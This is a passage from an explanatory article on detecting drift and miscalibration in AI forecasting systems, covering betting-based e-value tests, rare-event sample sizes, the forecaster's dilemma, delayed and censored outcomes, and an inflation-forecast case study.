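$$L_t=1+\lambda(D_t-m)$$

has an expected value of at most 1 while the expected $D_t$ is no higher than $m$. The stake $\lambda$ has to be small enough that the capital can't go negative. If $D_t$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean rises by 0.01, the best stake makes the capital grow by about 0.5% per question, and it reaches 20 after some 600 questions. Safe monitoring doesn't abolish the need for data.

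Both bets test the strong hypothesis that the system is at least as good on every question. Rejecting it shows only that the system was worse on some of them. In Henzi and Ziegel's case study of rain forecasts at four airports, two versions of a method had day-ahead Brier scores of 0.117 and 0.118 at Brussels. An ordinary test of the average difference was inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.07. But the e-value against the claim that the simpler version was at least as good every day exceeded 100.

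Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, argue that people usually want to know which forecaster is better on average, and that few would have believed one forecaster wins every time. They test the average difference with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals updated after each outcome. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true average difference up to that point, so checking after each outcome doesn't raise the error rate above 5%. The method needs scores with upper and lower limits, so it works with the Brier score but not the logarithmic score. It doesn't require the outcomes to follow a stable pattern.

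One study compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The Vegas odds were better on average, but the confidence sequence took about 10,000 games to show this clearly. Few AI forecasting systems will ever have a track record that long, and none will have one on such uniform questions.

An average over the whole track record can also miss recent drift, because a system that beat its control on 2,000 questions and has lost to it on the last 200 may still be well ahead overall.

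### Restarting the bet

A sceptic's capital has the same problem. While 90% of the events forecast at 0.9 happen, a sceptic who bets that the true rate is 75% typically loses about 7% of their capital per question. After 200 questions, they typically have about one two-millionth of what they started with. If the system then becomes overconfident and only 75% of the events happen, the sceptic first has to win back these losses, so a longer good record delays detection more. In this example, the capital takes about 190 more forecasts to reach 20 times its starting value, instead of the 33 it would take without the earlier losses.

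Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by sending in a new sceptic, with a fresh capital of 1, at every question. Whenever the fault begins, one of them has just started betting. An e-detector $M_t$ combines their capitals, either by taking the largest or by adding them all up. Nobody has to keep track of each sceptic separately, because with $L_t$ as the multiplier for question $t$ the two versions are

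$$M_t=L_t\max(M_{t-1},1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad M_t=L_t\,(M_{t-1}+1),$$

both starting from zero. The first is the CUSUM chart in another form. The logarithms of 0.833 and 2.5 are −0.18 and 0.92, the same scores as before, and a threshold of 20 corresponds to a control limit of 3. The new fault would therefore take about 27 forecasts to detect, or fewer if the chart happened to be above zero when it began.

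This speed comes with a weaker guarantee. Ville's inequality keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm below 5%. With an e-detector and a threshold of $1/\alpha$, a false alarm will come sooner or later, but the average wait for it is at least $1/\alpha$ questions. For the version that takes the largest capital, the actual wait can be much longer. With a threshold of 20, the guaranteed average is 20 questions, but the actual average is about 380 when every forecast is 0.9. If the developer can't calculate or simulate the actual wait, Shin and colleagues recommend adding up the capitals instead, because with the same threshold the sum always raises an alarm at least as early and has the same guarantee.

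They tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that did badly in the 2010–11 season, using the team's winning or losing margin in each game. The hypothesis was that the margin averaged −1 or lower, and the sceptics bet that the average had risen above +1. The researchers assumed no particular distribution, only that no margin would exceed 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000, a false alarm would take at least 1,000 games on average, or more than ten regular seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

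## Why rare events reveal so little

When events forecast at 90% start to happen only 75% of the time, about 30 questions can be enough to detect the change. Many users care more about rare events, such as a coup, a bank failure or a new pandemic, which a system might forecast at 1%. The same tests need hundreds of questions or more to detect drift in these forecasts, because the events rarely happen, and each non-occurrence is almost as likely under a wrong forecast as under a right one.

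### Seven events in 300 questions

Suppose a system gives 1% to each of 300 independent questions. It should see about three events, and its developer decides to raise an alarm at seven or more. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm:

| Questions | Alarm at | If 1% is right | If the true rate is 2% | If the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 events | 3% | 39% | 80% |
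| 900 | 15 events | 4% | 79% | almost 100% |

So 300 questions are enough to detect a risk three times as high as stated, but detecting one twice as high takes 900. If 200 of a system's questions resolve each quarter and a tenth of them have forecasts near 1%, collecting 300 such forecasts takes almost four years, and collecting 900 takes more than 11.

Betting against the forecasts is no quicker. A sceptic who thinks the true figure is 3% triples their capital with each event and loses 2% of it with each non-event. If the sceptic is right, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of 0.013 per question, a seventh of the rate in the earlier bet against 90%. The capital then takes about 230 questions to reach 20 times its starting value. If the true figure is 2% and the sceptic bets on that, this takes about 770 questions.

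Replay tests could supply rare events faster, but few of their questions cover such events. FutureSearch notes that interesting questions tend to be the ones the public is most uncertain about, and it plans to add more questions with probabilities near 0% or 100%.

### A record with no events

Many records of rare events contain no events at all. If the true rate is $q$, the chance that $n$ independent questions all stay quiet is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out at the 95% level:

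$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an event never happens in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. After 100 questions on which the event didn't happen, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 300 it could be 1%. If a system gave each of those 300 events a 0.1% chance, the real risk may therefore be ten times its forecast, even though none of them happened.

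Lowering the upper limit on the event rate to 0.1% takes 3,000 questions without a single event. Even if the true rate is exactly 0.1%, there is only a 5% chance of seeing no events in 3,000 questions, so a good system will usually need more questions.

Exaggerated risks are also hard to catch. Suppose a system assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 events when the true probability is 0.3%. The strictest alarm for too few events would go off only if none occurred. This would happen 5% of the time if the 1% forecasts were right, and only 41% of the time if the true probability were 0.3%.

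### What the scores register near zero

Stating 1% when the truth is 3% raises the expected Brier score by $(0.03-0.01)^2=0.0004$. The expected logarithmic score rises by

$$0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.01}+0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.99}=0.013.$$

Stating 50% when the truth is 52% adds a penalty of 0.0004 on the Brier score, the same as stating 1% when the truth is 3%. On the logarithmic score, the error near 50% adds a penalty of only 0.0008, while the error near zero adds 16 times as much. The logarithmic score suits an insurer better, because a risk priced at 1% that is really 3% means three times as many claims as expected.

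If a tenth of a system's questions have this error, its overall Brier score worsens by 0.00004. Even a change of 0.01 between two periods, which is 250 times as large, took thousands of questions to detect. Anyone worried about rare disasters has to score forecasts of them separately.

Switching to the logarithmic score helps less than its bigger penalties suggest, because the noise grows too. Suppose a rival system correctly forecasts 3% on the same questions. Showing that it scores better, with the usual 80% power, takes about 2,300 questions on the Brier score and 1,650 on the logarithmic one. The simple count needed only 300 because it has to distinguish a true rate of 3% from 1%, while the Brier comparison has to distinguish 3% from 2%, the rate at which the two systems would score equally.

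The logarithmic score also has a weakness, because one miss can erase a lead built over hundreds of questions. Over 300 questions, the rival, which correctly says 3%, should gain a total lead of 3.9 nats over the system that says 1%. If the system again says 1% on the next question, the rival says 0.01%, and the event happens, the rival's penalty is 9.2 nats and the system's is 4.6, so the rival loses its entire lead. That miss might reflect dangerous overconfidence, or the rival may have misread the resolution criteria.

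Some scorers raise every forecast below a floor, such as 0.1%, to that floor. This limits the penalty for any one miss, but forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% then get the same score. It seems better to publish the logarithmic score with and without the few largest misses, and to read those questions one by one.

### Scoring only the disasters

After a coup or a crash, people ask who predicted it. Lerch and colleagues point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that if forecasters are judged only on catastrophes that happened, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. The Brier penalty for an event that happened is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability. This penalty is smallest at $p=1$, whatever the true probability was.

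Suppose 1,000 possible disasters each have a true probability of 1%, and ten of them happen. A calibrated system forecasts 1% for each, and an alarmist system forecasts 50%. On the ten disasters that happen, the calibrated system's Brier score is 0.98 and the alarmist system's is 0.25 (lower is better). On all 1,000 questions, the calibrated system scores 0.0099 and the alarmist system still scores 0.25.

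This bias can appear even when no questions are discarded. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by their outcomes is enough to make calibrated forecasts look wrong. The paper's example is judging whether a shop's forecast was too low after it sells out of strawberries by midday. For yes-or-no questions, suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives a probability of 0.2 to 100 events and 0.8 to another 100. The 100 events that happen had an average forecast of 0.68, and the 100 that don't had an average of 0.32, so the system looks underconfident in both groups. Grouping by forecast instead, as a reliability diagram does, shows no error.

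A developer can cause drift by reviewing its forecasting system only after missed disasters. If the team rewrites the prompt each time so that the system would have caught the last disaster, the system's probabilities will gradually rise, and the team will never review the resulting false alarms.

Threshold-weighted scores are a way to concentrate on extremes without this bias. They apply to numeric forecasts, such as the number of deaths in a conflict next month. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome $y$ is at most $z$. The score adds up Brier penalties over all thresholds $z$, each with a weight $w(z)$ chosen in advance:

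$$\int w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Setting $w$ to zero below 1,000 deaths removes everyday variation from the score, but quiet months still count, because the score then penalizes a forecaster who gave a high chance of more than 1,000 deaths.

Suppose there are only two thresholds, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, and the true chances of exceeding them are 5% and 1%. A forecaster who gives those probabilities has an expected total penalty of 0.057, while an alarmist who gives 50% and 30% has an expected total penalty of 0.344. The total is a proper score because it is a sum of Brier scores, which are proper.

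For yes-or-no questions, a developer can get a similar effect by scoring only the questions that meet a criterion known beforehand, such as a market price under 5%. The system's own forecast is a poor criterion, because the system could then keep a difficult question out of the test by answering 6%. None of these methods produces more events, so the required sample sizes are as large as before.

### A 5% forecast that came true

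In the summer of 2026, forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Problems that year. The forecast, which Astral Codex Ten cites as a miss, shows how much a single surprise can prove.

In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but not without controversy. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a second Millennium Prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*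 gives its length as 17 million lines of Lean. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

Suppose a rival system had said 20% in the summer. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the rival gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the first group gave:

$$\frac{0.20}{0.05}=4$$

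Someone who had trusted both equally should now be 80% confident in the rival's view. Someone who had favoured the first group by 20 to 1, because of its long record on other topics, should still favour it by 5 to 1. In the betting test, the sceptic would have four times the starting capital, short of the 20 times needed for an alarm. Two more surprises like this on unrelated questions would raise that to 64 times. If no problem had been solved, the ratio would have been 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, which is close enough to 1 that beliefs should hardly change.

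The Riemann proof doesn't raise the ratio to 16, because the forecast was about at least one problem and the September result had already settled it. Neither forecaster had given a probability for a second problem. The proof does make the September result harder to dismiss as a freak result.

When an event forecast at 5% happens, it is just surprising enough to count as significant in a test planned beforehand, but not when the event was singled out because it happened. Forecasters give 5% to many events, and people remember the ones that happen. If 20 independent events are each correctly given a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them happens.

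The same selection makes bold forecasters look more accurate than they are. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who had predicted such a result, which he did in July 2025. But *2025 in AI predictions* lists a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Problem in 2025, and none did. To judge how accurate bold forecasters were, one would have to score their failed predictions as well as their successful ones.

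### The same proofs under other wordings

Astral Codex Ten doesn't quote the exact question behind the 5%, and the wording matters a great deal. In a similar question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts and superforecasters, how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that "solved" meant solved under the Clay Institute's rules, which require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland saw that a solution would have to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, and he lowered his forecast to 2%, partly to improve his Brier score.

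A proof from September or November 2026 misses that deadline. Mayland's 2% should therefore receive a Brier penalty of 0.0004, even though AI solved two of the problems before the deadline as an ordinary reader would understand it. If the 5% forecast used the same rules, its outcome for 2026 would be No, and the likelihood ratio against the rival would be 0.84 instead of 4.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has other conditions. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave this a 26.5% chance before 2030. The Riemann proof may not qualify, because Alpöge guided Claude towards a promising approach. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, because its rules predate such AI.

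A few oddly worded questions make little difference to a track record with hundreds of ordinary ones, but when the record has only one or two events, a single clause in a question's wording can make the system look either excellent or badly overconfident.

### One correlated miss or a systematic fault

The Millennium forecast looks worse when considered alongside other forecasts. In Todd's tally of the previous 18 months, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of Millennium rank was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

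The experts who see one large correlated miss have a good statistical point. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of ten AI milestones in the same year and four of them happen. If the milestones were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing four or more. But suppose there was a 10% chance of a fast year, when each milestone had a 41% chance, and a 90% chance of a slow year, when each had a 1% chance. The right forecast for each milestone is still 5%, but the chance of four or more is now 1 in 16.

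A forecaster can use this excuse only once. After a year like that, the forecaster has learned that progress is fast, and unless there is reason to expect a slowdown, the next forecasts for similar milestones should be nearer 41% than 5%. If they return to 5% and the milestones again arrive sooner than expected, something is wrong with the method. The clearest evidence of a faulty method therefore comes from forecasts made after the earlier misses were known. A long-range forecast from 2022 and another from early 2023 may both have failed for the same reason before anyone could learn from it.

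Forecasters' record on AI progress is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in its survey were mostly close. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best AI result was 40.7%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. But Todd forecast on LEAP in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most of the panel's, and the result was 94% by September 2026. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

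Older evidence is also mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged an earlier expert survey on 32 AI milestones about right overall, while Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

A lasting fault could plausibly come from how forecasters judge the pace of change. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense* (2023) suggests that forecasters learn from short-term questions that things change more slowly than people think, a lesson that may not hold over longer periods. Todd attributes his own errors to putting his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one after progress sped up in 2024. He says that he corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

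This evidence suggests a real fault in forecasts of AI capabilities a year or more ahead, especially in mathematics, but it doesn't support the broader claim that good forecasters always underestimate AI. It also covers very few separate years. Even if forecasts had been too low in all four years from 2023 to 2026, that would happen by chance 1 time in 16 if each year's error were equally likely to go either way.

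A simple prompt doesn't seem to fix the fault. Astral Codex Ten asked experts at the Forecasting Research Institute about telling an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress. They said the forecaster just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

### Pooling rare events

Few developers will ever have 300 questions about coups, but they can pool the ones they have with questions about bank failures, epidemics and other unlikely events. The stated probabilities needn't be equal, because the expected number of events is their sum. For example, 100 forecasts of 0.5%, 100 of 1% and 50 of 3% together imply three events. The 3% forecasts contribute half of that total, so the pool tests them more than the others.

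Pooling assumes that the errors on different topics point the same way. Suppose a system gives 1% to 100 coups and to 200 other events:

| True rates | Chance of an alarm from the pool (7 of 300) | Chance of an alarm from coups alone (4 of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for everything | 3% | 2% |
| 3% for everything | 80% | 35% |
| 3% for coups, nearly zero for the rest | 3% or less | 35% |

Pooling questions about different kinds of risk more than doubles the chance of detecting the error if the system underestimates all of them. But if it underestimates coups and overestimates the rest, the errors cancel and the pooled results reveal neither. Events within the pool may also depend on one another, as when a war brings down several governments, in which case 300 questions provide less evidence than 300 independent ones would.

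An evaluator who chooses the pool of forecasts after a surprise can reach almost any verdict. The Millennium miss is to be expected if it is pooled with all forecasts of 5%, since one in 20 of those should miss, but it is one of several misses in the same direction if it is pooled with forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics.

The forecasters had faced the same choice when they made the forecast. Mayland noted that the seven problems were roughly a century old on average and that mathematicians had solved only one, which pointed to a very low forecast. Results on mathematics benchmarks pointed to a higher one, but he wasn't sure how relevant they were. A developer can at least avoid choosing with hindsight by recording the pools in the log before the outcomes arrive.

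Partial pooling is a compromise in which each topic has its own error but borrows evidence from the others. Let $e$ be the number of events that the forecasts imply for a topic and $x$ the number that happened. Suppose that the ratio of true to stated risk averages 1 across topics, with a standard deviation of $s$. If the ratios follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, the best estimate of this topic's ratio is

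$$\frac{x+1/s^2}{e+1/s^2}.$$

Suppose the forecasts implied one coup and four happened. Taken alone, this record suggests that the risk is four times as high as stated. The estimate is 2.5 times with $s=1$ and 1.6 times with $s=0.5$, where $s$ is the developer's guess at how much topics differ. A few rare events per topic can hardly correct that guess if it is bad.

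## When outcomes arrive late

When a system forecasts rare events, its track record contains few cases where the event happened. Long-range forecasts leave the record incomplete for months or years, even on ordinary questions. This delay hides faults until enough outcomes have arrived, and the outcomes that arrive early are usually a biased sample.

### How long a fault stays hidden

ForecastBench's dataset questions make the wait easy to see, because Karger and colleagues gave each of them eight horizons. A forecast made on 21 July 2024, the day of the superforecasters' round, comes due on these dates:

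| Horizon | Due date |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 28 July 2024 |
| 30 days | 20 August 2024 |
| 90 days | 19 October 2024 |
| 180 days | 17 January 2025 |
| 1 year | 21 July 2025 |
| 3 years | 21 July 2027 |
| 5 years | 20 July 2029 |
| 10 years | 19 July 2034 |

The first published results covered only the four horizons up to 180 days. In December 2026, three of the eight forecasts still have no outcome. Outcomes can also change after the due date, because publishers revise the datasets that settle these questions.

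The horizon is only part of the delay, since one outcome proves little. If a test needs $n$ outcomes and the system makes $r$ relevant forecasts a month with a horizon of $h$ months, a fault takes about

$$h+\frac{n}{r}$$

months to detect. The earlier bet against overconfident forecasts of 0.9 needed about 33 outcomes. If a system makes 11 such forecasts a month, the alarm comes after about three months when the horizon is a week, and after 15 months when it is a year. By then, users will have received 165 faulty forecasts. Asking more questions shortens only the second part of the delay. With a ten-year horizon, even a million questions a month would leave a ten-year wait.

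Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated the effect of such delays on a classifier they had trained on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental-health condition. They generated artificial respondents and weakened the link between trouble at work and seeking treatment in 20 steps, each representing about 1.7 days, until it had half its original strength. The classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to 0.69. A detector raised an alarm whenever precision was more than 0.05 below its starting value.

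| Outcomes arrive after | First alarm |
|---|---|
| No delay | Step 6, about day 10 |
| One week | Step 10, about day 17 |
| One month | Never |
| One year | Never |

"Never" means that no alarm came during the simulation, which covered only about 33 days. With a one-year delay, no outcomes had arrived by the end. Each row uses the same data with a different delay, so in a longer simulation the first alarm would have come on about day 40 with a one-month delay and day 375 with a one-year delay.

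A gradual fault also keeps growing before the outcomes arrive. By the first alarm from the detector with the one-week delay, the link had lost 25% of its strength, but the outcomes that triggered the alarm dated from when it had lost 15%. With a one-month delay, the change would have been complete before the first alarm.

### Yes comes early and No comes last

Suppose a system gives a probability of 30% to each of 100 events happening within 36 months. The forecasts are calibrated, so 30 of the events happen, and we assume they are spread evenly over the three years. Like the earlier question about a minister's resignation, these questions can resolve as Yes on any day but as No only at the end. After 12 months, ten questions have resolved as Yes and none as No.

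Each Yes has a Brier penalty of $(1-0.3)^2=0.49$, so the interim score is 0.49. It stays there until the last day, when 70 questions resolve as No with a penalty of 0.09 each. The final score is

$$0.3\times0.49+0.7\times0.09=0.21.$$

Other checks go wrong in the same way. A reliability diagram at month 12 would show that 100% of the resolved events given a 30% chance had happened. A sceptic who bets that the true figure is 50% multiplies their capital by 0.5/0.3 with every Yes, and passes the usual threshold of 20 times the starting capital at the sixth event, in the eighth month. The bet is unfair because the sceptic collects on each Yes immediately but doesn't pay for any No until the end.

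Recalibrating the system on these resolved questions would push every forecast of 30% towards 100%, and forecasts of 100% would eventually score 0.70.

The bias is in the opposite direction for questions such as "Will the ceasefire last 36 months?", which can resolve early only as No. In a record that mixes both kinds of question, the two biases may happen to roughly cancel until the mix changes.

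Waiting a few years removes the bias if the number of forecasts stays steady. If the system makes 100 of these 36-month forecasts every month, then from the fourth year on, each month brings 30 Yes and 70 No resolutions, which is the correct mix. If the number of forecasts doubles every year, the bias remains, because the Yes resolutions come partly from large recent batches while the No resolutions all come from a much smaller batch made three years earlier. About 59% of the resolved forecasts are then Yes, and their Brier score is 0.33, for as long as the growth continues. Each new version of the system also starts with an empty record, so its first outcomes will again be mostly Yes.

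A record of resolved questions can also make distant events look easy to forecast. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, another forecasting site, after removing unresolved questions. The correlation between the Brier score and the time left until resolution was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. Forecasts made long in advance therefore seemed hardly worse than late ones, although later forecasts on any single question were generally more accurate.

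niplav suggests that long-range questions may be of an easier kind. Early resolution could be another reason, because the analysis measured time to the actual resolution and not to the due date. A ten-year question that resolves after a month then counts as a one-month question. In the example of 100 events, every forecast that resolves before month 36 has a penalty of 0.49, and nearly all those that last until month 36 have a penalty of 0.09. The same calibrated forecasts would seem to improve with distance.

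### Scoring an unfinished record

The safest remedy is to score complete cohorts. The developer groups forecasts by due date and scores none of a group until all of it is due, even if some events happened long before. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, give this a formula for any length of time $t$:

$$\text{BS}(t)=\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i:\,c_i\ge t}\big(o_i(t)-p_i(t)\big)^2$$

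Here $c_i$ is how long ago the system made forecast $i$, $p_i(t)$ is the probability it gave to the event happening within $t$, and $o_i(t)$ is 1 if the event happened within $t$ and 0 otherwise. Only the $n_t$ forecasts with $c_i \ge t$ count.

This only requires the developer to know the date of every forecast and be able to find out the outcome of every question. But applying the score to the current system assumes that nothing important has changed since those forecasts were made.

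A developer can shorten the wait by asking for forecasts over several horizons at once. If the system had also given each of the 100 events a 10% chance of happening within 12 months, the developer could score those forecasts at month 12. With ten Yes and 90 No outcomes, the Brier score would be 0.09, which is what a calibrated forecast of 10% should get. ForecastBench's eight horizons have this advantage. However, the 12-month score doesn't test the system's forecasts for the other two years.

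If the system gave only the 36-month forecasts, the developer can still compare the number of events so far with the number expected by now. If events are spread evenly over the 36 months, a forecast of 30% implies 10% within the first 12, so 100 such forecasts imply ten events by month 12. Suppose 18 have happened. If the forecasts were right and the questions independent, the chance of 18 or more would be 1 in 100. The developer therefore has good evidence that the forecasts are too low two years before the cohort is complete.

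The comparison depends on when the events are assumed to happen. If the monthly risk stays constant until the event happens, the expected number by month 12 is 11.2 instead of ten, a small difference. But if half of the events normally come in the first year, the expected number is 15, and 18 or more would happen by chance about one time in four. A question about an election in month 30 adds nothing to the expected number before then. A developer should therefore record a timing curve for each question when the system makes the forecast, or have the system supply one. Counting events also shows only whether forecasts are too high or too low on average, unless there are enough events to count separately for high and low forecasts.

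Medical statisticians have another method, inverse-probability-of-censoring weights. Many patients in a medical study are still alive when it ends, or drop out before anyone knows their outcome, which statisticians call censoring. In 1999, Graf and colleagues proposed giving more weight to the kinds of outcome that censoring tends to hide. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) explains that researchers will probably observe an early death, while a patient who lives for a long time is more likely to leave the study before dying. The long survivors who remain therefore get more weight, to represent those who left.

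Let $G(s)$ be the probability that the developer can follow a question for at least a time $s$, and let $T_i$ be the time at which event $i$ happened. The weighted Brier score for $n$ forecasts with a horizon of $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{event by }t}\frac{(1-p_i)^2}{G(T_i)}+\sum_{\text{no event by }t}\frac{p_i^2}{G(t)}\right].$$

Questions that are still open and haven't reached $t$ add nothing directly, but the weights allow for them.

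Suppose a system made 100 of its 30% forecasts 36 months ago, another 100 a year later and another 100 a year after that. So far 30, 20 and 10 of the events have happened, and 70 questions in the oldest batch have just resolved as No. The resolved questions alone have a Brier score of 0.27. The weights correct this:

| Outcome | Number seen | Share of forecasts old enough | Weight | Weighted number |
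|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in months 1–12 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Yes in months 13–24 | 20 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Yes in months 25–36 | 10 | 1/3 | 3 | 30 |
| No after 36 months | 70 | 1/3 | 3 | 210 |

The weighted numbers are 90 Yes and 210 No, which is 30% of 300, and the score is 0.21.

The method doesn't work for the original example at month 12, when all 100 forecasts were a year old. No forecast had been open for 36 months, so $G(36)$ was zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The method needs some forecasts that are old enough, and if only a few are, each of those gets a huge weight. Kvamme and Borgan cap the weights in their experiments, for example at 100, which makes the score more stable but slightly biased.

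Graf's version estimates $G$ from all the questions together. It assumes that how long a question can be followed is unrelated to whether or when its event happens. This assumption fails if, for instance, a company stops tracking questions once the event looks unlikely. In 2006, Gerds and Schumacher relaxed it by letting $G$ depend on recorded features, such as the topic. Follow-up then has to be unrelated to the event only among questions with the same features. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) warns that this approach still fails if the model for $G$ is wrong or if something unrecorded affects both follow-up and the event.

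These assumptions are a serious weakness for detecting drift. Questions are still open mostly because their forecasts are recent, so the method assumes that recent forecasts are as good as old ones. Suppose the newest batch is faulty and its events have a true probability of 60%. In its first year, 20 of them happen instead of ten. The weighted score rises only from 0.21 to 0.23, while the score of all three batches will eventually be 0.25. Counting the events in the newest batch shows the fault much more clearly, because 20 or more events where ten were expected would happen by chance only about once in 500 times.

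Adding the forecast date to the recorded features doesn't help. If the features determine exactly how long a question can be followed, $G$ is 1 up to that time and 0 afterwards. Kvamme and Borgan show that the weighted score then reduces to the biased score computed only on resolved questions. A forecaster gets the best expected result on that biased score by assigning 100% to every event whose question isn't due yet.

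Kvamme and Borgan found signs of this bias in data from KKBox, a music-streaming service. They compared two models of how soon customers cancel. One ignored customers whose outcome was still unknown, which biased it towards predicting cancellations, and the other allowed for them. For longer periods, the biased model scored better with Graf's weights, but the other scored better on complete cohorts. For an AI forecasting system, whose log contains the date of every forecast, complete cohorts and counts of events to date seem better than weights.

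### Bets with overlapping horizons

Complete cohorts solve the problem of selection, but long horizons complicate tests that a developer repeats as outcomes arrive. Suppose a system forecasts inflation 12 months ahead, once a month. When it makes its February forecast, nobody knows the outcome of its January forecast. An oil shock in the autumn may then make both forecasts wrong, along with several others. A sceptic who bet against each forecast and multiplied the results would count the same shock many times, as in the earlier example of five questions about one election.

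Arnold and colleagues solve this by splitting the forecasts into $h$ interleaved streams, where $h$ is the horizon in periods. With a 12-month horizon, one stream contains the forecasts made every January, another those made every February, and so on. Within a stream, each forecast's outcome is known by the time the system makes the next forecast, so a separate sceptic can bet on each stream in the usual way. The average of the 12 sceptics' capitals is a valid e-value on any date chosen in advance.

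It isn't safe to stop as soon as the average reaches 20, however. Each sceptic's bets are fair given the outcomes in that stream, but the other 11 streams contain later news about the same economy. Ville's inequality, which limits how often a lucky sceptic can ever reach a threshold, therefore applies to each stream but not to the average. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, use a stricter rule from Arnold and colleagues. It takes the highest capital that each stream has reached so far, $M_k$, and raises an alarm when

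$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h}M_k\;\ge\;\frac{e\ln h}{\alpha},$$

where $e$ is Euler's number, 2.718. The probability of ever having a false alarm is then at most $\alpha$. The penalty $e\ln h$ is about 3.0 for $h=3$, 4.9 for $h=6$ and 6.75 for $h=12$. At the 5% level, the threshold for 12-month forecasts is therefore 135 instead of 20.

The small number of outcomes in each stream reduces power more than the penalty does. A stream of January forecasts gains one outcome a year, so a bet that needs 33 outcomes would take 33 years. This is mainly a problem for a single series. ForecastBench's fortnightly rounds would need seven streams at a 90-day horizon, but each round has many questions to bet on.

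### Inflation in three economies

Grob and colleagues tested this method on inflation forecasts made 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead for the United States, Switzerland and the euro area. They used monthly data up to April 2025, starting in 1960 for the United States, 1983 for Switzerland and 2001 for the euro area. They used the first 40% of each series only to train the models, which left 470 one-month-ahead forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area.

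Three of the nine forecasting methods were very simple: a normal distribution around the latest figure, another around the average of the last 20 months, and the spread of the last 20 figures. The other six were an autoregression, which extends recent changes in inflation; three vector autoregressions, which model about 20 economic series together; a dynamic factor model, which condenses those series into a few common factors; and a random forest. None of the nine was a language model. The researchers re-estimated the models every month from the data up to that point, but used recent versions of it, which may contain later revisions.

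The sceptics bet on the PIT, the forecast percentile at which each outcome fell. For comparison, Grob and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each full sample. This standard test measures the largest gap between the actual distribution of the percentiles and an even one. At a horizon of one month, it missed several faults that the bets found:

| One-month forecasts | Full-sample p-value | Highest e-value | When the evidence built up |
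|---|---|---|---|
| United States, autoregression | 0.26 | 18,000 | 1990s |
| United States, vector autoregression | 0.31 | $6\times10^{30}$ | Financial crisis of 2008–2009 |
| Switzerland, vector autoregression | 0.97 | 20,000 | Financial crisis |
| Euro area, dynamic factor model | 0.82 | 19 million | From late 2022 |

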